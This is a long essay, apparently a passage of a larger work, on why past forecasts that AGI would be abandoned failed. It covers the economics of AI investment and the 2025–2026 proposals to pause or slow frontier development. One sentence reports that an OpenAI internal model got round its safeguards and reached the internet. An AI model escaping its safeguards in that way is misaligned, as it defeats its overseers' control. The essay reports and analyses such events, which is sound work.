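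*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) argues that as the field turned to narrow problems, it came to rely on the programmer's intelligence to solve each one and stopped trying to put intelligence into the machine. Deep Blue's designers, for example, worked out how to search chess positions quickly, but the machine could not play any other game.

By 2001, people could no longer tell from the name "AI" that a researcher wanted to build a machine with general intelligence. Several researchers who did want that agreed to write a book together, and in 2002 three of them, Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss, chose "artificial general intelligence" for its title. Few people had noticed when Gubrud used the term five years earlier. Voss says that even two decades later, only a tiny number of the tens of thousands of AI researchers were working directly on AGI. He runs a company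 with its own design for AGI, so he has a commercial reason to discount everyone else's work. But the group would have had little need for a new name if most of the field had still shared its goal.

### Aircraft and birds

Some researchers thought AI should give up its old goal, or at least the part that involved resembling people. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford argued that passing the Turing test was not a sensible aim for AI. To pass, a program has to hide whatever it does better than people, such as arithmetic. One program that won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, made deliberate typing mistakes and corrected them at human speed. The test also gives no credit for partial success, and its result depends on what the judges think a machine is like. Some Loebner judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed and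 informative paragraphs.

They also asked who would want such a machine, since there is no shortage of people. American Heritage's writer had the same doubt, arguing that a computer that really thought like a human would worry, get bored and change its mind.

Hayes and Ford compared AI with the history of flight. For centuries, inventors who wanted to fly copied birds, building flapping wings and sometimes attaching a beak. This was reasonable when nobody knew which parts of a bird mattered. The Wright brothers divided the problem into lift, power relative to weight, stability and steering, and solved each part with whatever worked, including box kites and vertical fins that no bird has. The science of aerodynamics developed around such machines, and only then could people explain how a gull's wing works. Aircraft now fly at three times the speed of sound, and nobody minds that they still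 can't land on a branch or that, as Hayes and Ford wrote, "no aircraft will pass the Turing Test for flight".

Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, made the same comparison and complained that AI researchers were building statues when people needed tools. He predicted that probably no machine would ever pass the full Turing test, because a machine built to pass it would have little practical use. He was sceptical that the ability to pass would emerge in computers just because they had enough memory and speed.

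The comparison is a good argument against imitation. Deep Blue did not need to imitate human players to win at chess, and Peter Norvig of Google gave another example at the Dartmouth conference in 2006. Statistical programs could by then translate between Arabic and English tolerably well, although nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic. Modelling a human translator would have taken much longer.

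The comparison with flight is a poor argument against general ability, however. The Wright brothers still flew without feathers or flapping. AI researchers could likewise give up human-like conversation, moods and typing errors and still want a machine that can do most kinds of work. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI describes such a machine and doesn't require it to resemble a person. Whitby himself wanted a definition of intelligence that referred to neither humans nor machines, much as aerodynamics covers both gulls and airliners. Someone who found such a definition might be better placed to build AGI.

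Hayes and Ford had a separate argument for specialised machines. They looked forward to owning several "idiot savants", one to mow the lawn and another to prepare their taxes, and observed that people rarely criticise a machine for doing only the job it was made for. This argument is reasonable for lawnmowers. For office work, it depends on whether fifty specialised programs are cheaper and easier to use than one general program, which can't be determined from the history of flight.

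The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a third lesson from aircraft. *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compares today's AI to aircraft and human-level AI to a trip to the Moon. Aircraft will transform the world, but better ones will never reach the Moon, because that takes rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks therefore expects a very long wait for human-level AI. He doubts the current method, but does not predict that nobody will ever find one that works. He admits that he held these beliefs first and then looked for an analogy to fit them.

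### What happened to Whitby's forecast

Whitby had good reason to be confident in the 1990s. A writer for American Heritage who had judged the Loebner contest found that a couple of questions were always enough to expose a program. One program said it owned two cats, and when he asked it about declawing, it eventually said that guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the experiments in which judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human. They call this the first evidence that any system passes a standard version of the test with a judge, a person and a machine. Whitby could reply that a five-minute conversation is not the test "in its entirety". But he expected failure because he thought nobody would bother to build a machine for the purpose. That turned out to be unnecessary, since OpenAI made GPT-4.5 as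 a general assistant and the experimenters only had to instruct it to play a certain kind of person.

The result also slightly weakens the comparison with aircraft. An LLM learns by predicting what people wrote, which is a form of imitation, even though it isn't built like a brain. Hayes and Ford may be right that resembling a person is a bad final goal for AI, but copying people turned out to be a very productive way to train a machine.

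### Announcements that the search was ending

Frederick Allen wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1994 that traditional AI was "a backwater at best" and that its grand vision had nearly vanished. Hayes and Ford quote him and reply that he was perfectly correct if the vision was to pass the Turing test, and that the rest of the field was flourishing.

In 2006, the fiftieth anniversary of the first Dartmouth meeting prompted more commentary of this kind. John McCarthy, who had organised the meeting, told Bradbury (2006) in *It's a no-brainer* that it had brought human-level AI much less close than he had hoped. Saul Haydon Rowe of Corpora, a company whose software judged whether press coverage of a client was favourable, thought human-level intelligence was unnecessary. He wanted to use much simpler technology to deliver 80% of what a fully conscious system would do.

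Not all of these disappointed or practical people had given up. McCarthy still thought human-level AI was likely by 2056, though not assured, although 41% of voters at the anniversary conference chose "never". A year earlier, Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, had founded a company to reach human-level AI by studying the brain.

Kassan, in *A.I. Gone Awry*, an article for *Skeptic* magazine, used Hawkins's company as his example of a futile quest. He wrote that much of the work in AI had little to do with the original goal, and he tried to calculate how hopeless that goal was. The human cortex has about 10¹⁵ connections between neurons. If a program needed one line of code for each, and Microsoft Windows has about 40 million lines, then:

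10¹⁵ / (4 × 10⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁷

The program would be 25 million times larger than Windows. Large software projects often fail, so Kassan put the chance of finishing this one at effectively zero.

By the same rule, OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020, was a project more than 4,000 times the size of Windows. The paper that introduced it had 31 authors. A team that small could build it because nobody had to write the parameters by hand. Kassan had noticed that a brain model's complexity might lie in its data rather than its code, but he dismissed the distinction as unimportant.

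In 2018 Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, said that researchers had "pretty much stopped trying to mirror human thinking out of the box". Axios' *AI researchers are halting work on human-like machines* presents this as the view of one leading expert and includes no count of researchers or projects. Moore said people were concentrating on engineering what others had already invented, and he expected big advances from it. He was himself interested at the time in chips that use very little power.

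Moore may well have been right about what most of his colleagues were doing, and he was partly right about where progress would come from. In June 2018 OpenAI released its first GPT model, which combined the transformer, published by Google a year earlier, with the old technique of predicting the next word. Axios also cited Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently said that the field needed to start over. Hinton was criticizing backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters, but developers still use it to train LLMs.

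The claims of 2021 mostly go back to a talk that the investor Peter Thiel gave that November at COSM, a technology conference. The Next Web reported his remarks under the headline that Bennett also used for his column. Thiel said that Elon Musk had stopped talking about AGI, and that Google's co-founder Larry Page was "off to Fiji" and seemed to be working on it less hard. He treated Musk as an indicator of Silicon Valley's mood. In support, the article cited Fjelland's paper and a tweet in which the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane said she had yet to see any work on AGI that she could take seriously. None of this measured how many people were working on AGI or how much money they had.

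A fuller account of the talk, Mind Matters' *Silicon Valley Insider* (2021), gives a different reason for the change of mood. Thiel had known AGI's promoters for two decades, and he said they now talked about existential risk and "don't actually want any of this stuff to happen anymore". This doesn't suggest they had found AGI impossible, since people who fear it presumably think somebody might build it. Thiel said he was not in a position to judge whether it would ever arrive. Mind Matters nevertheless ran another piece on the talk under the headline "Artificial General Intelligence Isn't Happening".

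### The laboratories that kept the goal

While these people were predicting that interest in human-level AI would die out, a few organisations were openly trying to build AGI. Legg, one of the three people who had chosen the term, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started in 2015 and put AGI in its charter in 2018, the year of Moore's remark. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to support that aim. A smaller community around Goertzel held its own AGI conferences. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020) was released the week of that year's conference. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, some months before Thiel's talk.

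For years the best-known results from DeepMind and OpenAI were in games, and critics could fairly call them narrow. Training networks to predict text led to more general systems. In 2018 a company that wanted to translate contracts and sort customers' complaints would normally have used two systems, each trained on its own labelled examples. A network that predicts text can learn both skills from the same training, because its data include translated passages and angry letters, and learning what they mean helps it predict them.

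GPT-3 showed that a user could then select a skill by typing. Suppose someone enters three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The most probable continuation is the fourth word in French, so the network translates it, although nobody trained it specifically to translate. Anyone could now ask in a sentence for a judgment of the tone of press coverage, which had been Corpora's speciality.

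ChatGPT made this obvious to the public in November 2022, a year after Thiel's talk. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, in 2023, so if his interests are a sign of wider trends, the trend had reversed within two years. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta aimed to build general intelligence.

Some people who had kept pursuing human-level AI did not approve of LLMs, the method that revived interest in it. Voss and Jovanović wrote in 2023 that LLMs were extremely unlikely to become AGI with minor improvements, because they do not keep learning after training and do not reason reliably. If they are right, companies are again pursuing human-level AI, but with a method that won't achieve it. Either way, the forecasts that people would lose interest in the goal were wrong.

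### Why the forecasts failed, and what they had right

The forecasters tended to look at what most researchers were doing, but a goal can survive even if very few people pursue it. If 99% of a field of 20,000 researchers abandoned AGI, 200 would remain, several times as many as wrote the GPT-3 paper. A small group still needs a rich sponsor, but DeepMind and OpenAI each found one.

They also treated work on narrow problems as a loss to the general goal, but some of that work later became essential to it. Google's researchers designed the transformer for machine translation, and the GPUs that train LLMs descend from chips made for video games. Whitby thought general conversational ability was unlikely unless somebody aimed at it, but much of what made it possible was developed for other purposes.

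The critics were often right about the methods of their time, such as expert systems, but they wrongly expected the goal of human-level AI to disappear along with those methods. Hayes and Ford also predicted rather well what a machine would be like if engineers built it from useful techniques without copying people: "lightning-fast and superhumanly accomplished in some ways, curiously inept in others". This fairly describes today's LLMs, which can prove theorems but still make mistakes that a child would notice.

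Losses of interest can also last a long time. AI took about two decades to recover from the collapse of the late 1980s, so someone who predicted in 1987 that funders would turn away for the rest of their career could have been right. But the claim that people will abandon human-level AI would be true only if interest stayed low for much longer than twenty years.

Repeated premature announcements that interest in AGI had ended do not prove that it will always return, because the record would look just as bad shortly before people gave up for good. A permanent end would also be hard to recognize early, since cancelled grants, executives who stop discussing AGI and researchers who move to other topics would look much the same at the start of a twenty-year pause.

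## How the pursuit of AGI could still end

Every past loss of interest in human-level AI turned out to be temporary, but the next one might not be. Investors could stop paying for the work, or specialised systems could make it pointless. Researchers could decide that the goal makes no sense, and governments could forbid it. Any of these changes could also last twenty years and then reverse, so anyone forecasting "never" has to estimate how likely people are to give up for good.

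### The chance that people give up first

Suppose that AGI is possible and affordable. Each year there is a chance *h* that people give up for good and a chance *s* that somebody succeeds, and neither chance changes over time. Otherwise the work goes on for another year, with a probability of 1 − *h* − *s*. Adding up the chances that people give up in the first year, the second, the third and so on gives:

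P(never) = *h* + (1 − *h* − *s*)*h* + (1 − *h* − *s*)²*h* + … = *h*/(*h* + *s*)

If *h* is 1% and *s* is 5%, P(never) is 0.01/0.06, or about 17%. The last factor in the formula for P(built), the chance that people pursue AGI to success, would then be about 83%. Other values give:

| | *s* = 1% | *s* = 5% | *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.5% | 33% | 9% | 5% |
| *h* = 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| *h* = 2% | 67% | 29% | 17% |

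Only the ratio of *h* to *s* matters. A small yearly chance of giving up therefore matters much more if AGI is very hard, because people have more time in which to give up.

A stop counts towards *h* only if nobody ever reverses it. If a financial crash had a 10% chance each year of halting the work, and one such halt in fifty were permanent, it would add 0.2 percentage points to *h*. A worldwide ban with a 1% chance each year and a 30% chance of being permanent would add 0.3 points, even though it is ten times less likely. These numbers are invented, but they show why the permanence of a stop matters as much as its likelihood.

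The formula's constant chances are a simplification. *s* might rise as computers get cheaper, or fall if researchers use up the easy ideas. If it fell fast enough, people might keep trying forever without succeeding, which the formula does not allow for.

### If the money runs out

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to make capital investments of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Most of that pays for chips and data centres. Sales of AI are growing quickly but are still much smaller. The third-quarter figures come from Fitzgerald, Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026):

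| Third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies | about 210 |
| Revenue of Amazon's cloud business | 46 |
| Revenue of Google's cloud business | 31 |
| Revenue of Anthropic | 17 |
| Revenue of OpenAI | 10 |

Adding up the revenues would overstate income from AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI pass much of their income on to cloud companies, which also have many customers who don't use AI. Together, the two laboratories were earning at a rate of about $108 billion a year, or 15% of what the four companies were investing.

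Comparing one year's investment with one year's revenue is a little unfair, since a data centre earns money for several years. But if the four companies went on investing $730 billion a year in equipment that lasted five years, they would eventually have to replace $730 billion of it every year. Customers would then have to pay at least that much, nearly seven times what the two laboratories were earning, on top of running costs. Advertising, search and ordinary cloud services would cover some of it, and Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. The gap could therefore close, but it could also stay open for years.

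The companies can no longer easily pay for all this out of their own earnings. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations produced $144 billion more cash than they invested. In the same period a year later, the surplus was $1.3 billion, according to a Turkish press account, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, and the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could invest up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

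The laboratories are more exposed. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion by the end of the decade. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was still spending about $2.10 for every dollar it earned. Its annualised revenue then stayed at roughly $50 billion for two months, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a *Wall Street Journal* story published in the *Hindustan Times*.

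A crash would force OpenAI to abandon some of its contracts, leave data centres unfinished, and postpone the largest training runs. If progress depends mainly on ever larger runs, as Dettmers thinks, a crash could delay AGI by decades.

A fall in investment would not stop all AI research. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies invested about $250 billion in 2024, the year OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, so cutting the 2026 total by two thirds would only return it to that level. Google has a profitable business to support its AI laboratory, and the Chinese government could go on paying for research after American shareholders lost patience. Published methods and downloaded models would survive too. When telecoms companies went bankrupt after 2000, others bought their optical fibre cheaply. Bankrupt AI companies would leave behind cheap chips, though chips wear out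 and go out of date much faster than fibre.

A crash seems even less likely to end the pursuit for good, because lack of money would have to keep AGI out of reach of every later generation, including those that could easily afford today's largest experiments. If performance per dollar improved by only 10% a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $8.5 million in fifty years, which a university could afford.

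Companies might instead choose to stop developing new models and keep selling the ones they have. Reed Albergotti of Semafor, quoted in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, argues that slowing down would benefit the laboratories financially, because each improvement costs exponentially more. This makes sense for the industry as a whole, but the first company to stop would probably lose customers. The *Journal* story attributes OpenAI's flat sales largely to the lacklustre debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2, which gives the company a strong commercial reason to build a better one.

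### Drexler's services

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that advanced AI is better understood as a growing collection of services, each of which completes a limited task with limited resources, than as a single mind with its own goals. To plan a bridge, for example, an engineer might use one service to analyse the soil, another to calculate loads and a third to estimate costs, and then decide what to build.

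His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nearly everything people want from AI is some task, and a service can do a task without having goals of its own.
2. Developing AI also consists of tasks, such as preparing data, designing networks and testing the results.
3. Services can therefore automate the development of new services.
4. A collection that can keep producing new services can eventually cover any task that a general agent could do.
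5. People therefore don't need a general agent, which would also be harder to control.

Drexler said that nobody would need such an agent to get the benefits, but not that nobody would build one. He also expected the whole collection to reach a superhuman level. If it could do a large majority of office tasks from a simple prompt, it would satisfy Togelius's definition of AGI, which allows the work to come from any number of programs. Therefore, only people who think AGI has to be a single agent can use Drexler's case to argue that it will never be built.

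The industry has developed partly as he expected. Programs now hand subtasks to one another, and AI does a growing share of the work of building AI. But most of these programs run on a few general models, and the reason is largely commercial. A laboratory pays once to train a general model and can then adapt it cheaply to many tasks. If *F* is the cost of training it, *a* the cost of adapting it to one task and *c* the cost of building a specialised system from scratch, the general model is cheaper to develop when the number of tasks *n* satisfies:

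*F* + *na* < *nc*, so *n* > *F*/(*c* − *a*)

Suppose the general model costs $5 billion, each adaptation $1 million and each specialised system $20 million. The general model is then cheaper for anyone who wants to automate at least 264 tasks. The US government classifies jobs into more than 800 occupations, each of which includes many tasks.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a similar reason in an interview reported by R&D World. He said speech, images and text are "all kind of one model" with slight changes. OpenAI pulled back from its video generator, Sora, because Sora needed a separate line of development and was very expensive. Brockman said two different lines are hard to sustain when computing power is scarce. This suggests that a shortage of money or chips could push companies from specialised models towards general ones.

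Specialised systems have an advantage when a customer repeats one task a huge number of times. If a general model costs one cent more per use, a company that uses it ten billion times a year pays an extra $100 million, so building the $20 million system would save it money. In October 2026 OpenAI itself released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for high-volume jobs such as processing invoices. But developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, so a market for small models can increase demand for large ones.

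A general model can also use specialised tools. Marcus is right that AlphaFold is superb at predicting molecular structures and doesn't need unrelated skills such as writing sonnets. A general model could run AlphaFold, read the results and suggest an experiment, which makes both programs more useful. The success of specialised systems would end the pursuit of AGI only if a program that can choose between them and combine their results added little.

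Many customers also want something that finishes the whole job. The essayist Gwern argued in 2016 that a system that can choose its own actions will outperform one that only answers questions, so people will have an economic reason to turn tools into agents. If a program finds a fault in a company's software, the company will probably want it to fix the fault, test the fix and watch for new problems. Each step could be a separate service, but someone or something has to keep track of the purpose of the work, and paying a person to do that is expensive.

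### Brynjolfsson's tools for workers

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson wants AI research to move away from its aim of building human-like machines, which he calls the Turing trap, because of its effect on workers. Wichers's *The Turing Trap* sets out the ten theses of a talk Brynjolfsson gave at Stanford in 2023. He argues that the more closely a machine resembles a person, the more likely it is to replace one. Replacement tends to lower wages, and people who lose their wages also lose economic and political power, so they become less able to change the arrangement. A machine that does what people can't has the opposite effect, because it makes their work more valuable and can create new jobs.

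He thinks businesses automate too much, partly because many countries tax labour more heavily than capital. Suppose taxes add 30% to the cost of a worker and 15% to the cost of a machine. A worker who earns $100,000 then costs the firm $130,000, while a machine priced at $110,000 costs it $126,500. The firm saves money by buying the machine, even though the machine uses more of the economy's resources.

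This is a good argument for changing the tax system, but Brynjolfsson is recommending what to build rather than predicting what will happen. His first thesis is that human-like AI would have enormous benefits, and his last is that the incentives to replace workers are excessive. If he is right about the incentives, companies will go on pursuing human-like AI unless governments act. Wichers points out that acting would be hard for governments, since higher taxes on capital might slow growth and lower taxes on labour would leave less money for public services.

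Equal taxes might not turn companies away from general models anyway, because the same model can replace one worker and help another. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Its headcount had grown by about 170% in a year. One very fast-growing company can't show how AI will affect employment in general, but Anthropic evidently still wanted more people after automating most of its coding. If a government subsidised tools that help workers, the best of them might run on the same general models it had hoped to discourage.

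### Giving up an unclear goal

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think that AGI is not a coherent goal. In *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), they call it a vague term whose definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. One of their examples is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to the ability to generate $100 billion in profit. By that test, a sufficiently profitable chess program could count as AGI even though a brilliant but unprofitable robot could not.

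They also object to the word's political effects. If people believe that AGI will soon cure diseases and solve climate change, they may neglect more ordinary remedies and let companies avoid responsibility for present harms. Hanna and Bender link such promises to a bill the US House of Representatives passed in 2025, which would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1, so the promises had less influence than Hanna and Bender feared, at least in that case.

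Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues made a more academic version of this case in a 2025 paper that asks researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's "north-star goal". They argue that the word creates a false impression of agreement among people who want different things. In their view, it also lets researchers put off saying what a system is for, and makes it harder to tell good science from bad, because nobody can test whether a project has moved closer to an undefined target. They recommend specific and more varied goals, and a say for people outside the field.

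Yann LeCun attacks the "general" in AGI. In December 2025, he argued publicly with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about whether human intelligence is general at all, and supported his view with a calculation. Imagine that the eye sends the brain one million signals, each either on or off. There are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and since a yes-or-no rule can give either answer to each pattern, the number of possible rules is:

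2^(2^1,000,000)

If all the connections in a brain can store about 10¹⁵ bits, brains can differ in at most 2^(10¹⁵) ways, which is a vanishingly small fraction of the possible rules. LeCun concluded that people are highly specialised and seem general only because they can't imagine the problems they can't solve. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

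LeCun's calculation is correct, but it applies to every finite machine and doesn't show that a computer can't match a person. Although he rejects the term "AGI", he has kept most of the ambition and named his new company Advanced Machine Intelligence.

People could also drop the goal because they think they have reached it. Musser recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had trained them to do. If they were right, the claim that AGI will never be built is already false. But their announcement did not persuade companies that the work was finished, and the four largest investors have roughly tripled their annual spending since 2024. Joscha Bach, who helped establish the study of AGI, still wants a system that learns and reasons better than people after reading far less than they have.

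If everyone stopped using the word "AGI" tomorrow, Anthropic would still owe money for computers, OpenAI would still need a better model than GPT-6.2, and customers would still pay for a program that does more of their work. The replacement word could also be more ambitious. Meta named its research division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and the voluntary agreement that American AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is about "Super Intelligence".

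A vague goal can even be harder to abandon, because nobody can show that the project has failed. If AGI were clearly defined, a funder could see when ten years of work had produced no progress towards it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues may be right that researchers would do better work with specific goals. But one researcher could choose to build a program that does an accountant's job, and another could choose a lawyer's. If enough of these projects succeeded, researchers would come close to AGI without aiming at it.

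### Calls to slow down or stop

Governments could also end the pursuit of AGI by banning it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most-cited researchers in AI, were among the first to sign. The ban would last until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it could proceed safely and controllably.

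This is a real prohibition, but it doesn't cover AGI as such. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A machine as good as an average professional would be legal, though regulators might struggle to stop companies from improving it once it was built. The ban would end if certain conditions were met. If they never were, it would be permanent, and this is probably the most realistic way for such a statement to prevent AGI from ever being built.

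Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling for an international halt so strict that nobody could own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without monitoring. But they see the halt as a way to gain time, perhaps for people to become intelligent enough to do the work safely.

Most 2026 proposals are much more modest. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The letter doesn't call for using the tools yet, but says that society may need "the option to buy time" and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the benefits of AI would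 be enormous.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea on September 12. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes him, and to spend it on making AI safer. He was not asking companies to stop training models. OpenAI did stop some of its own work that month, after an internal model got round its safeguards and onto the internet. It paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

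Both companies made new proposals on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require tests and independent evaluators, limit the use of AI to improve itself, and slow the development of the most advanced models. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He suggests a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a much stronger new model to improve its successors.

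On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far a superintelligent system may exceed human intelligence. Companies would raise the limit in steps as their safety methods improved. According to UA.News, OpenAI says it would rather give up superintelligence than sacrifice human control to build it. But a limit above human intelligence would still permit AGI. OpenAI would measure a model's intelligence partly by how well it predicts text, which is an uncertain guide to what the model can do.

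Some critics want more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. The proposals compare as follows:

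| Proposal | What it would restrict | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | All development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Does not apply |
| Amodei | The pace of the most advanced work | As safety measures catch up |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI may exceed human intelligence | In steps, as safety methods improve |
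| Lifland | AI research and development | After an agreed slowdown, or if talks fail |

None of them asks for a world that never has AGI.

### Why a pause adds nothing to *h*

*h* is the yearly chance that people give up for good, so it doesn't include temporary pauses. If a treaty stopped all work for ten years and everything then resumed as before, *h* and *s* would both be zero during the pause. Every later event would happen ten years late, but *h*/(*h* + *s*) would be the same as before.

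A pause can still change the result indirectly. Suppose *h* is 1% and *s* is 5%, and a five-year pause prevents success but not a permanent end, because a war could still destroy the industry or voters could make the pause permanent. P(never) would then be:

1 − 0.99⁵ + 0.99⁵ × 0.167 ≈ 0.21

That is four percentage points higher than without the pause. The slower pace that Amodei wants would have a smaller effect. If it halved *s* for two years and left *h* unchanged, P(never) would rise from 16.7% to 17.5%. A slower pace could also lower P(never), because extra work on safety might prevent a catastrophe that would have permanently ended AI research.

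A permanent slowdown would matter more. If a laboratory built a much stronger model every six months, and a law made it do nothing for 90 days after each one, the cycle would take nine months. If *s* fell by a third as a result, to 3.3%, P(never) would rise to 23%. This estimate overstates the effect of Amodei's waiting period, because laboratories could keep using their older models during the wait.

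### The pauses so far

The pauses since October 2026 have been short and partial. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but smaller experiments continue. It also decided to wait 14 days before using any new leading model to make future models more capable. Dozens of its engineers have moved from improving models to work such as safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

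According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR had reported a few weeks earlier that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Even if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks of a year, at that pace it would still make almost 1.8 times the previous year's progress (2 × 46/52).

Outsiders can't easily check such a pause either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed to investors in October a delay of more than a month, and the company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risks. OpenAI released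 GPT-6.2 within about two months of its September pause.

Agreements between companies face further obstacles. Competitors who agree to slow down might be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether this would be legal. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, which sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and President Trump has also been sceptical. A government could remove the legal obstacle by ordering the slowdown itself, but its order would not apply in other countries.

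A permanent ban would have to be worldwide and get stricter over time. Today the largest training runs need huge data centres, which inspectors could find. But if the computation needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI's researchers estimated for language models, it will fall by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years. A run that now needs all 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 would need about 29 kilowatts, roughly what two dozen American homes use. A ban would drive away many of the people who make training more efficient. If that doubled the halving time to 16 months, the run would still need only about 5 megawatts after ten years.

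Countries have kept some dangerous technologies under control for decades, but not perfectly. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A ban on AGI could be violated in the same way, and the prediction that AGI will never be built would then hold only if every violator failed.

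## How these doubts compare with forecasts that AGI is near

If somebody builds AGI soon, people will have had little time to give up on it. The formula *h*/(*h* + *s*) gives the probability that AGI is never built, where *h* is the yearly chance that people give up for good and *s* is the yearly chance that they succeed. If *h* is 1%, raising *s* from 5% to 50% lowers that probability from 17% to 2%. Some forecasters think AGI could realistically arrive that soon, and in November 2026 several of them moved their predicted dates closer.

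### Dates from 2027 to 2032

The best-known target is OpenAI's, which is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would work under human supervision to improve AI models and make them safer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported "strong progress" towards the target. OpenAI said it had already built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI gives no probability of meeting the 2028 target.

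The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier.

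These forecasters shortened their timelines much further on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. A company that had one would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

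In July 2026, forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, were for later dates. The median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, one program must pass four tests, including a Turing test and a set of Winograd problems. The tests for the "first general AI system" are harder and include assembling a complicated model car.

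| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | How it relates to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
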